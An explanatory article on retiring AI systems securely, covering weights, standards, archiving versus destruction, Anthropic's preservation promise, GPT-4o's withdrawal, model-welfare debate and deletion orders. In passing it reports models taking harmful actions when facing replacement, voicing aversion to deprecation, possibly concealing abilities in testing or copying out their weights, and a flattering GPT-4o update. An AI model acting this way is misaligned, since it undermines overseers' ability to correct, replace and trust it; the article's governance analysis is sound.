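# Secure Decommissioning of AI Systems

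## What retiring an AI system involves

Decommissioning an AI system means ending its use and ensuring that nobody can misuse it, that it cannot restart by accident, and that nobody can return it to service without authority. Organisations usually retire a system because a better model replaces it, business needs or regulations change, or keeping it available costs more than it is worth. Much of the work is similar to retiring other software, such as warning users, closing accounts and clearing disks. The main difference is that most of what an AI system can do is stored in a file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can keep using the model after the service has closed.

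### Weights, checkpoints and inference

A modern AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers. During training, a program runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The final numbers are called *weights*, or parameters.

*Inference* means running the finished model. A computer turns the input into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and converts the result into text, an image or a decision. This doesn't change the weights. Inference requires the weights, a comparatively short program that specifies how to combine them with the input, and hardware with enough memory, but not the training data or the people who built the model. Running a copy costs a tiny fraction of what training cost.

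A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training, often stored with the data needed to resume. Developers save checkpoints so that they don't have to restart a long training run from the beginning if it breaks down. Each checkpoint is a working model. A late one may be nearly as capable as the released version, and one saved before safety training may answer requests that the released version refuses.

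An *AI system* is the model together with the software, data, credentials and hardware through which people use it. The system includes usage logs, filters on dangerous requests and bans on abusive accounts. These are separate from the weights, so anyone who runs a copy of the weights alone runs the model without them.

How much storage the weights take is a matter of multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

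A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a network link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in under half an hour at full speed. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up only 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Engineers can also store each parameter less precisely. Using half a byte per parameter shrinks the trillion-parameter model to 0.5 TB, with some loss of quality.

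Checkpoints meant for resuming a training run are larger. For each two-byte weight, a common training method also stores a more precise copy and two running averages, at four bytes each. The total is 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the same model. Twenty such checkpoints fill 280 TB, so the material to find and erase can be more than a hundred times the size of the model that customers used.

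A copy of an AI system's weights is identical to the original and works just as well. Copying doesn't change the original file, so an owner can't tell from inspecting it how many copies exist. The storage system or network may have logged that someone read the file, but only if an administrator turned on logging and kept the records.

### Deprecated, retired, archived, destroyed

Four words describe how far a model has gone towards its end.

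| State | Service | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecated | Still working, with an announced or expected end | In use |
| Retired | No longer on offer | May still exist |
| Archived | No longer on offer | The owner deliberately keeps them in storage |
| Destroyed | No longer on offer | The owner has made every copy under its control unrecoverable |

After a model is retired, someone may decide to archive or destroy its weights, or nobody may decide what happens to them. The last case is the least secure, because the files usually stay where they were and nobody is responsible for guarding them.

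Not all providers use these words the same way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a customer page called *Model deprecations* that defines a deprecated model as one closed to new customers but available to existing ones until a set retirement date. The page's other states are active, legacy (no more updates) and retired. All four describe the service, so customers cannot tell from them whether the model's weights still exist.

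Claude Opus 3 is archived, in the terms of the table, because it has been retired but its weights still exist. Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has kept the weights because it has promised to preserve those of every publicly released model for at least the lifetime of the company.

Even a "destroyed" model may still exist, because the term covers only copies under the owner's control. A *residual copy*, one that remains after the owner believes the model has been removed, may be in a forgotten backup or on a former partner's server. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, erasing the developer's own files has little effect on its availability.

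### Three failures to prevent

**Misuse of surviving weights** happens when someone obtains a remaining copy of a retired model and uses it to cause harm. Suppose an insurer trains a model on years of customer letters, uses it to draft replies, and later shuts the service down. A contractor had put a copy in a cloud storage folder for testing, and the folder remains after the contract ends. Two years later, an intruder finds it, extracts customers' personal details from the model, and uses it to write fraudulent letters in the insurer's style. The insurer doesn't see any of this because the requests never reach its servers.

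**Unintended activation** occurs when a retired system, or some part of it, starts working again without anyone deciding that it should, and it can happen without an intruder. Suppose a water company stops a model that orders spare parts for its pumps. An engineer ends the program but leaves in place the supervisor software that restarts it after a crash. A power cut reboots the server, the supervisor software starts the model, and the model places orders based on months-old data through a purchasing account that nobody closed. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training chapter on AI systems that handle personal data, describes a milder case in which a bank retires its fraud detector but customers still receive false alarms about their cards because one interface stayed on.

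**Unauthorised redeployment** occurs when a person deliberately puts a retired system back into use without the required approval. Suppose a lender withdraws a credit-scoring model after finding that it marks down applicants from certain districts. The replacement is slower, so a regional manager with a quarterly target asks a colleague to reconnect the old model, which the manager found in the company archive and still has permission to read. The manager may mean no harm and may not know why the model was withdrawn, but the lender is now making decisions with a system it had judged unfit.

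These failures require different precautions, so no single step completes a decommissioning. If the water company had erased its main copy of the weights but left the supervisor software and an automatic backup running, the system might have restored itself. The lender could have closed every account and interface and still left a readable file in the archive. Neither company's precautions would have covered the contractor's folder.

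### What the standards require

The general guidance that organisations are most likely to encounter comes from ETSI, a European standards organisation, and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both cover the end of a system's life briefly, and neither gives clear instructions about model weights.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European Standard adopted on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard covers deep neural networks, including generative AI, but ETSI did not design it for academics who build systems only for research and never deploy them, although those models also have weights. The last of its 13 principles, "Ensure proper data and model disposal", contains two provisions. Both use "shall", which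 marks a requirement in ETSI standards.

An ETSI provision covers transferring or sharing ownership of a model or its training data. The developer or operator must involve the *data custodians*, who control permissions for the data and are responsible for its integrity, and must "securely dispose of these assets". The stated purpose is to stop security problems passing from one instance of a system to another. Read literally, the disposal requirement is odd, because a company cannot transfer a model it has already disposed of. ETSI presumably means that the original owner should dispose of its own copy once the new owner has one, but that reading does not work when two parties share ownership.

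The ETSI standard's provision on decommissioning is a single sentence, which requires the organisation to involve the data custodians and "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". It does not mention weights, though another part of the standard requires developers to give confidential weights proportionate protection. Because the organisation judges what is "applicable", it could delete its logs and settings, keep every copy of the weights and still make a fair case that it had complied. One could argue against this that weights are a kind of data and that the provision's heading refers to model disposal. Anyone who checks a decommissioning against this standard should ask about the weights separately.

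The companion report, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or TR 104 128, goes further, but it offers examples and binds nobody. Its general advice is a policy for deleting "data and models", with data custodians validating each deletion. It then applies the advice to four imagined organisations:

- A company whose chatbot runs on another firm's model deletes conversation logs, prompts and configurations, and has the custodians verify that the data used to adapt the model is gone.
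- A company that runs a fraud detector deletes its historical transaction data, configurations and model weights.
- A provider of a large language model platform warns its customers, then deletes the data they uploaded once the notice period ends.
- A developer of an open-access model deletes training and test data, intermediate versions and unreleased models.

Only the fraud detector's entry mentions weights by name. The open-access developer's entry also covers them, because its "intermediate versions" are effectively checkpoints. The platform provider's entry is weak because it covers only what customers uploaded, even though the provider probably holds the most capable model of the four organisations.

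In an annex to the guide, ETSI comes closer to stating a required outcome. The end of life has to ensure that the system "cannot be reinstated", consistently with regulation such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This is a better test than a list of things to delete because it covers all three failures, but it is a loosely worded comment in a table. Read strictly, it would forbid archiving, since people archive weights partly so that they can run them again, but it could also be read more leniently as forbidding only a return to service that the law would not allow.

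Several of the standard's earlier requirements also help with decommissioning. ETSI requires an inventory of assets and their connections, and an audit trail that covers the management of models throughout their life. Developers must also release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file, for the model components they supply to others. A matching hash proves that a file found on a server is an exact copy. Hashes can't be used to detect a *derived model*, one made from another by further training, compression or merging, because any change to the file changes the hash. ETSI also recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state after an attack, which makes the final clean-up harder because every backup they keep for that purpose is another copy to find.

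The term "sanitisation" can mislead readers because the ETSI standard uses it to mean cleaning the data that goes into a model, whereas in storage security it means treating a disk so that recovering its contents is infeasible for a given level of effort. Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, reported in January 2026 that ETSI was still developing its method for assessing conformity with the standard.

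NIST's guidance is voluntary and broader. The relevant entry in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management Framework, is GOVERN 1.7. It states a desired outcome: the organisation has procedures for decommissioning AI systems "safely and in a manner that does not increase risks" or make the organisation less trustworthy. How to get there is left open. For generative AI, NIST adds two suggested actions in a separate profile, NIST AI 600-1. Organisations should have protocols that ensure they can deactivate a system when necessary, and when they decommission one they should consider:

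- requirements to retain data
- data security, including leaks after decommissioning
- dependencies on other data, connected devices and AI systems, upstream and downstream
- the use of open-source data or models
- users' emotional entanglement with the system.

The last item matters for security because people who have grown attached to a chatbot have a reason to press for its return or look for a copy. This list also leaves out model weights, although in the same profile NIST counts their confidentiality, where it applies, as part of information security. Both bodies name weights as something to protect in general but omit them from their decommissioning instructions.

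ETSI's provisions lean towards deletion, but NIST warns in the Playbook that accompanies its framework that indiscriminate deletion can itself increase risk. A regulator may require the model, or investigators may need it to establish what went wrong. The Playbook therefore suggests that organisations set rules for where and how long they store retired models. It lists usernames and passwords among the material that may need preserving so that someone can understand or run the old system. That advice needs care, because live credentials kept with an archived model are what the regional manager in the lending example would need. Closing the accounts and keeping a record of which ones existed serves an investigator nearly as well. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards.

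### The order of the work

The training chapter advises planning the decommissioning in advance, ideally when the system is first conceived, and *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* also recommends telling everyone concerned the expected date, since somebody may rely on the system without the team's knowledge. When the time comes, the sequence matters mainly because erasure is irreversible and because a copy that nobody has found cannot be erased or guarded:

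1. Decide whether to archive or destroy the weights.
2. Check what the law requires the organisation to delete or keep, and revise the decision if necessary.
3. Find every copy, and everything that depends on the model.
4. Switch the system off so that it stays off.
5. Secure the weights in storage, or erase them.
6. Prove that the work was done.

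## Deciding whether to archive or destroy the weights

The first step in decommissioning a model is to decide what happens to its weights once the service closes. The owner can archive them, destroy them, or archive them until a set date and then destroy them. The owner should make this choice explicitly and write down the reasons, because the next person to handle the files will need to know why they were kept.

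Most reasons for keeping a model apply only to the version that people used, so an owner can often archive that version and destroy the much bulkier training checkpoints. The main exception is a developer that wants the checkpoints to study how some behaviour arose during training. A company whose chatbot runs on another firm's model may have no weights of its own, in which case the provider decides what to keep.

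### Reasons to keep the weights

Destroying a model's weights is irreversible, whereas an owner who archives them can still destroy them later. Retraining would not recover the same model, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a second run on the same data would produce a model that makes different mistakes. The second run would also cost roughly as much as the first, and the data may no longer be available.

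Investigators may need the weights to reproduce a retired model's mistakes. Suppose an applicant complains two years later that a lender's old credit-scoring model rejected them because of where they lived. The logs contain the application and the score. To find out whether the address affected the score, an investigator has to run the same model on the same application with a different address.

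Researchers also need old models for comparison. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* gives the example of measuring how quickly AI capabilities are improving, and describes this as a fairly uncontroversial reason to keep them. *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025) adds that an old model's knowledge stops at a particular date, so researchers can test how it responds to an idea published afterwards. They can't do this with a newer model that has already trained on it.

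Storing a model is much cheaper than continuing to offer it. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz, describes what keeping an old model in service requires. Engineers must keep it compatible with systems that change around it, and the company must either hold hardware ready for occasional requests or make users wait while the model loads. An archived model requires none of this until someone wants to run it.

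### Reasons to destroy them

A thief can take stored weights for as long as they exist, and the risk adds up. If the chance of theft is *p* in any one year and stays the same, the chance of at least one theft in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If archived weights have a 1% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of theft is about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. Theft is as irreversible as destruction, since erasing the original doesn't remove the thief's copy.

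One rough way to weigh this is to ask whether another year of storage is worth its cost:

*B* > *S* + *p* × *H*

*B* is the expected benefit of having the model for another year, *S* is the cost of storing and guarding it, and *H* is the harm a theft would cause. If a theft would do £50 million of harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is £500,000 a year, probably far more than the price of the disks. Few owners can estimate these quantities well, but the comparison shows why a policy that suits a harmless model may be wrong for a dangerous one.

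To argue for destruction, Haggstrom imagines that a model in public use for some time turns out to be extremely capable at designing biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. Haggstrom considers this plausible because users have often found new abilities in models months after release, and a capable enough model might conceal abilities during testing. Keeping the weights could then be unacceptably reckless, since an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out.

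Tessera and Janus dispute that older models are much of a liability. They argue that attackers are limited mainly by capability, and that people can already download unrestricted models that are often more capable than the retired ones. They cite a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which targeted about thirty organisations and depended on the newest tools available. They are discussing access through a company's service, but the point also applies to theft, because stolen weights add little to what a criminal can do if a better model is free.

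That reply is convincing for a model that is several years behind, but less so for one retired young. Developers do retire models young. For example, Anthropic's list of model deprecations shows that it retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after releasing it. The harm from a theft is therefore likely to be greatest soon after retirement and to shrink as public models catch up. An owner worried about dangerous abilities should decide at once, because this reason for destroying the weights gets weaker after the first few years.

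A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested storing the dangerous model offline in a highly secure facility, letting safety researchers study it there, and setting a date for permanent deletion. Under this compromise, the owner would learn why the model was dangerous without having to guard it forever. But the weights would still exist during the years when they were most worth stealing, so the compromise makes sense only for an owner that can protect them.

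Personal data is a separate reason to destroy the weights. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and someone with the weights may be able to extract them. A patient's diagnosis may be just as sensitive in ten years, even if the model is outdated by then. The law may also require the owner to delete or retain the weights.

The organisation that promises to guard the weights may not always hold them. A buyer may have different plans, and a bankrupt company's administrator may treat the files as an asset to sell. Even under the same owner, a later manager may want to put the model back into use. An archive needs a named person in charge and a plan for what happens to the weights if the organisation is sold or closes.

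### Anthropic's promise and Claude Opus 3

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of publicly released models, including Claude Opus 3, for at least the company's lifetime. The promise also covers models deployed for significant internal use from that date on. It doesn't mention training checkpoints, and it makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

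Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving the weights of retired models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement, so the company hopes a less threatening retirement process will reduce that risk. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

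Haggstrom accepts that the four reasons together make a considerable case for preservation, but thinks the promise should not have been unconditional. An exception for models that Anthropic can no longer secure would answer much of this objection, but would make the promise less reassuring to anyone who values it for the models' sake. Mowshowitz criticises the time limit. The promise would not protect the weights if the company closed, so Mowshowitz suggests arranging in advance for another organisation to take them over.

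Anthropic also promised to write a report on each model when it deprecates it, and to keep the report with the weights. For the report, staff interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences about future models. Anthropic does not promise to act on these preferences. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement and included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, a support page for people losing a model they like.

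Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it in January 2026 and announced the next month that all paying subscribers to its chat service could still use it, and that developers could request access through the API. Opus 3's answers in its retirement interviews included a wish to keep writing about subjects of its own choosing. Staff suggested a blog, and the company planned to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Employees would review and post the essays without editing them, and would rarely veto one.

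Anthropic has not promised to do this for other models. It hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but developers' requests to retired models such as Opus 4.1 normally fail.

Opus 3 is an unusual case of archiving because the company must also keep a working copy on servers that customers can reach, with the usual monitoring and access controls. Anyone planning something similar should budget for running a service as well as for storage.

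Other developers also announce when models will leave service. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) collects the dates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published by 13 November 2026. Google, for example, was due to start automatically redirecting requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones on 1 December. Customers can use these dates to plan changes to their software, but a retirement date doesn't show whether the developer will keep the weights. A customer who cares about that should ask for a written answer.

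Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a 2026 review of the welfare section of a later Claude release, also describes other leading developers as taking model welfare much less seriously. Both are a commentator's comparisons, not surveys of which models companies keep. A developer may well preserve every old model for research without announcing it, as Mowshowitz assumed Anthropic had been doing before its promise.

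### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The best-documented case of users wanting a model back is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept as the ChatGPT default for 451 days. OpenAI removed it when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the apologies and "strategic retreat" that followed, and GPT-4o soon returned. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model again, and it did so on 13 February.

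More than 20,000 people had signed petitions against the second withdrawal, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the independent researcher Wu (2026) studied what the campaigners wanted. Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o, posted on the social network X from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu wrote definitions for the reasons and demands users expressed, and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, apply them to the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify.

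About 40% of those posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The most common reason, given in 37% of the posts with a reason, was trust or a continuing relationship with the model. Its style or the quality of its answers was mentioned in 31%, and 28% argued that no other model was an adequate substitute. These groups overlap because a post could give up to two reasons.

The posters' demands are more useful for deciding whether to keep the weights. Wu found a specific demand in 27,560 posts. In 42% of these, the poster wanted access restored or maintained, and in 46%, the poster wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. Only 976 posts (3.5%) included a request for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently. Most campaigners apparently wanted to keep talking to GPT-4o. A copy that OpenAI kept private would not let them do that, but OpenAI would need one to restore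 the model later.

People who post under a campaign's hashtag are its supporters, so the study's figures can't show how many of ChatGPT's users missed the old model. The average account also posted almost ten times. Wu has only partly checked the classification. On a sample of 200 posts, a human researcher's labels for the main reasons agreed moderately to well with the majority label from five language models, with scores from 0.52 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Wu has not yet run the same checks on the demands, so the 3.5% figure is provisional.

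An owner that wants to be able to bring a model back must decide which version people would recognise and save that one, along with the settings around it. Wu describes how OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly while people were using it, and once reversed an update that had made it too flattering. Developers could use the later ChatGPT version through the API until 17 February 2026, but OpenAI never issued them a fixed, dated copy of it, and their most recent dated copy was from November 2024. OpenAI plans to withdraw the remaining dated copies on 14 January 2027, according to TecAdmin. From September 2025, ChatGPT also moved some sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to other models, so even the right weights would not have reproduced what users experienced.

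A model's popularity is a poor guide to whether it should return to service. The Decoder reports that some users called GPT-4o a friend or a lifesaver, while doctors linked it to psychotic episodes. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it led to less unhealthy emotional reliance. An owner can reasonably keep a model like GPT-4o for research and refuse to offer it again. The record stored with the weights should state why the model was withdrawn, so that a later manager who knows only that users want it back doesn't restore it.

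### Whether models have interests to protect

Some critics think Anthropic's promise does too little for the models themselves. The most persistent are at Anima Labs, a San Francisco research nonprofit that campaigns for model preservation. Tessera and Janus founded it in 2025. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay dated 20 November, is the group's most recent statement of its objection. Alignment here means getting AI systems to act as people intend.

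Starlight argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being withdrawn, and that withdrawing them anyway is disrespectful. Withdrawing them may also make alignment harder because, as Tessera and Janus explain, later models learn from text about how companies treated earlier ones. If that text shows companies discarding models without regard for their stated preferences, later models may learn to treat developers as opponents and hide what they would otherwise reveal.

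Tessera and Janus define deprecation as the end of public access, and they assume that the company preserves the weights. They still regard this as a loss because users' conversations and working habits with the model are interrupted and do not simply resume years later. They also point out that a company that can bring a model back may never do so. Their alternatives include withdrawing a model only when demand falls below a sustainable level, or handing it to an independent foundation.

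The evidence on models' preferences comes mainly from Still Alive, a project for which Anima Labs collected 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about their withdrawal. The lab reports that all current Claude models expressed a preference for continuing, including to interviewers with very different dispositions. It has published the transcripts, so others can check how it reached that conclusion.

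A model's answers about its own retirement are hard to interpret. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about death and loss, so they can produce a moving answer about ending whether or not they have any experience of it. The answers also depend on who asks and how. When Anthropic reported that Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement, some regular users objected that it had seemed shocked and afraid in their conversations. Mowshowitz doubted that either response showed the model's real view, since an interviewer can lead a model towards drama as easily as towards calm. He supported collecting a wider range of interviews, including some by outsiders.

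Anima Labs' *What Makes a Welfare Eval Good* warns that when one model questions another, distortions such as suspicion of being tested can make the resulting numbers useless or misleading. It also warns that AI judges have their own biases. Both warnings apply to any large set of automated interviews, including the lab's own.

Starlight acknowledges newer models are much less averse to deprecation than older ones. She suspects the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company in ways that damage them. She may be right, but if strong aversion is evidence that withdrawal harms models, and weak aversion is evidence that the harm has gone deeper, it is unclear what result would count against the claim. The essay is also unfinished, and the lab's founders did not review it before publication.

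Others think the models have no interests to consider. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes current language models as a "stateless bag of floating point numbers" that companies copy and shut down constantly. Willison could not take seriously the idea that Claude 3 Opus has morally relevant preferences about its retirement. The Decoder objects that publishing a model's retirement essays and discussing its wellbeing may encourage vulnerable users to believe that a chatbot is conscious.

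A more drastic proposal is to remove the features of models that might support a claim to rights. The Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, has called for developers to do this, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. Mowshowitz thinks it would damage both the models' abilities and their alignment. Haggstrom takes the welfare argument seriously as a precaution, but rejects the argument that companies should preserve models to avoid provoking them. He thinks that if a developer has to adjust its policies to keep an AI system from reacting dangerously, it should never have deployed the system.

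Much of this disagreement has little effect on the choice between archiving and destroying weights. Willison fully supports archiving them, for reasons unrelated to the models' wishes. Anima Labs takes archiving for granted and wants continued access as well. The possibility that models have interests somewhat strengthens the case for keeping the weights, and respecting those interests takes little extra effort when the owner would keep the weights anyway. That possibility would affect the outcome mainly where theft or personal data gives a strong reason to destroy the weights. In those cases, the evidence about models' preferences is too uncertain to outweigh a serious and identifiable danger to people.

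### The decision for three models

The table shows how these reasons apply to three imagined models. The first is a small classifier that a hospital trained on its own patients' records to decide who needs urgent attention. The second is a general chatbot of ordinary ability that a developer offered to the public. The third is exceptionally good at hacking, and its developer let only approved organisations use it. In all three examples, the law is assumed to leave the owner a choice.

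| | Hospital triage classifier | Ordinary chatbot | Model with restricted hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason to keep | Re-examining a decision that may have harmed a patient | Research, and users who may want it back | Studying the abilities and building defences against them |
| Main reason to destroy | Patient data that someone could extract | Personal data from training or from users' conversations | Theft by criminals or a hostile state |
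| Can similar models replace it? | No, an investigation needs the exact version | For most tasks, but not for every user or study | Not until public models match it |
| Decision for released weights | Archive for a fixed period, then destroy | Archive, with regular reviews | Destroy, unless the owner can protect one offline copy for a specific study |
| Decision for checkpoints | Destroy | Destroy those with no research use | Destroy |
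| Reason to change the decision | An open complaint or investigation | Evidence that personal data can be extracted | Public models reach the same ability |

For the hospital, the fixed period should last as long as a patient could still bring a complaint about the model's decisions. The hospital should store every version it used on patients, with the dates each was in service, because if it keeps only the last one, it may be unable to explain a decision made by an earlier version. When the period ends, there is little reason to keep a file that may contain patients' details.

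Archiving is easiest to justify for the chatbot, because comparable models are already available and a thief would gain little from stealing it. If the developer also trained a version on users' conversations, it should decide separately whether to keep that version. Users attached to the chatbot deserve to know whether its weights still exist, but the developer should not imply that keeping them means the service will return.

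The hacking model is the hardest case, and a real developer will soon face something like it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview, which it had offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. By late November, it had not set a retirement date. Destroying the model would break the company's preservation promise, if that promise covers it. An owner that has made no such promise should destroy the weights by default, and ask anyone who wants to keep them to name the study that needs them, the person responsible for the copy and the date it will be erased.

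## When the law requires deletion or retention

An owner can choose between archiving and destroying a model only where the law allows either. A regulator may order the owner to destroy the weights because the developer obtained the training data unlawfully. It may instead order the system off the market, which usually leaves the weights intact. Other rules forbid deletion, either for a fixed number of years or until a lawsuit ends. Several of these duties can apply to a model at once, so the owner should check all of them before erasing anything.

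### US orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies destroy models built on unlawfully obtained data. Lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement*, after an older remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. A company that deletes only the data keeps most of what it gained, because a trained model no longer needs the data. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the first use to 2019, when the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete any algorithms derived even partly from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users.

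The best-known order is against Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021), the company applied face recognition to most users' photos by default while telling them it was off unless they enabled it. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum used images from the app to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, on terms set out in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*.

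The FTC took similar action in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a children's weight-management app called Kurbo. The FTC alleged that the company had collected information from children under 13 without the parental notice and consent that US law requires. According to the FTC, a court approved the order on 3 March 2022. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), from the law firm Wiley, quotes the order's wording on models.

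Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in its stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that this use was unfair, and the company agreed to settle in December 2023. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a judge signed that February, banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years.

| Company | What it had to delete | Deadline | Evidence of compliance |
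|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Photos and videos from users who had asked to close their accounts | 30 days | Sworn statement |
| Everalbum | Numerical descriptions of faces made without consent, and any model developed even partly from users' biometric data | 90 days | Sworn statements, and a compliance report after a year |
| WW | Any model developed even partly from children's data collected through Kurbo | 90 days | Sworn statement |
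| Rite Aid | Customers' images connected with facial recognition, and any data or model derived from them | 45 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid | The same material held by third parties, which Rite Aid had to tell to delete it | 60 days to send the instructions | Copies of the instructions and of any replies |

All three orders cover models developed "in whole or in part" from the data, so a face recognition model trained mainly on licensed photos would still have to be deleted if Everalbum had added a few of its users' pictures. A derived model is almost certainly covered too, since its starting weights came from the affected one. The wording is less clear about distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one, but a company that relied on this ambiguity to keep a distilled model would be taking a considerable risk.

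The main evidence of deletion was the company's statement, made under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand Everalbum's records and interview its staff. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reported that the agency had promised to publish the one-year report. The order specified no technical test, which would have been hard to design because it is difficult to prove that no copy of a file exists.

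Rite Aid's order goes further than Everalbum's because it deals with copies that other organisations hold. The company had to identify everyone who had received the material, apart from government bodies, and demand written confirmation of deletion. It then had ten days to pass each reply to the FTC. However, Rite Aid only had to ask for deletion, not ensure it. A recipient that ignored the demand would not normally have breached the order, which bound only Rite Aid and anyone acting together with it.

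Everalbum paid no fine. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, explained in a statement that the agency could not seek penalties for such practices when it first discovered them. He welcomed the destruction of the models as a correction to the FTC's earlier settlements with Google and Facebook, which had let those companies keep technology improved with improperly obtained data.

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* argues that regulators and litigants now often use the remedy inappropriately. They first used it against models built on unlawful data, but have since used it against models whose use causes the harm. The criticism is partly justified in Rite Aid's case, where the ban on use probably protected shoppers more than the deletion did, because without the ban, the company could have bought another system.

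### The FTC's retreat in 2025 and 2026

Several recent settlements have required less. In 2025 the FTC proposed an order requiring Apitor, a Chinese toy maker, to erase the data it had collected from children unless it obtained their parents' consent, according to The Record. In June 2026 the agency ordered an education company to delete unnecessary data after a breach exposed the details of more than 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026). Neither report mentions models.

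In March 2026, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view orders to delete data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but that every option remained available. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reported the remark on the day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require anyone to delete anything.

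Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) describes a document in which Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, including three million photos, even though the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. On 16 April, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. It did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. Clarifai could have derived many models from the photos over twelve years, so its statement is difficult to assess without an inventory.

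The FTC can also cancel an existing order. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, after finding little evidence that the tool had harmed consumers, according to Mintz (2026). That order had not required Rytr to destroy a model. The change of policy does not by itself release a company from a deletion order. These orders can last for decades (Everalbum's runs for at least twenty years) and bind the company until the FTC or a court changes them.

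### When European authorities may order a model erased

Under the GDPR, national data protection authorities can order a company to erase unlawfully processed personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which these authorities coordinate, considered how this applies to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. According to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), the opinion says an authority may impose a fine, temporarily restrict processing, or order the company to erase particular people's data or the unlawful part of a dataset. Depending on the facts, the authority may also order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

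Erasing a model must be proportionate, and the authority can consider whether the developer could correct the violation by retraining. A developer with enough lawful data to train a replacement can therefore argue for retraining first. But retraining produces new weights without changing the old file, so the developer still has to erase the old model and its checkpoints if they contain the unlawful data.

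Much depends on whether anyone could extract personal data from the weights, a risk that the EDPB (2024) recognises. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that if the developer has truly anonymised the model, its earlier unlawful training should not make later use unlawful. An owner that wants to keep a model trained on data of doubtful legality should therefore test whether anyone can extract that data, and keep the results. The data protection authority could still penalise the original training.

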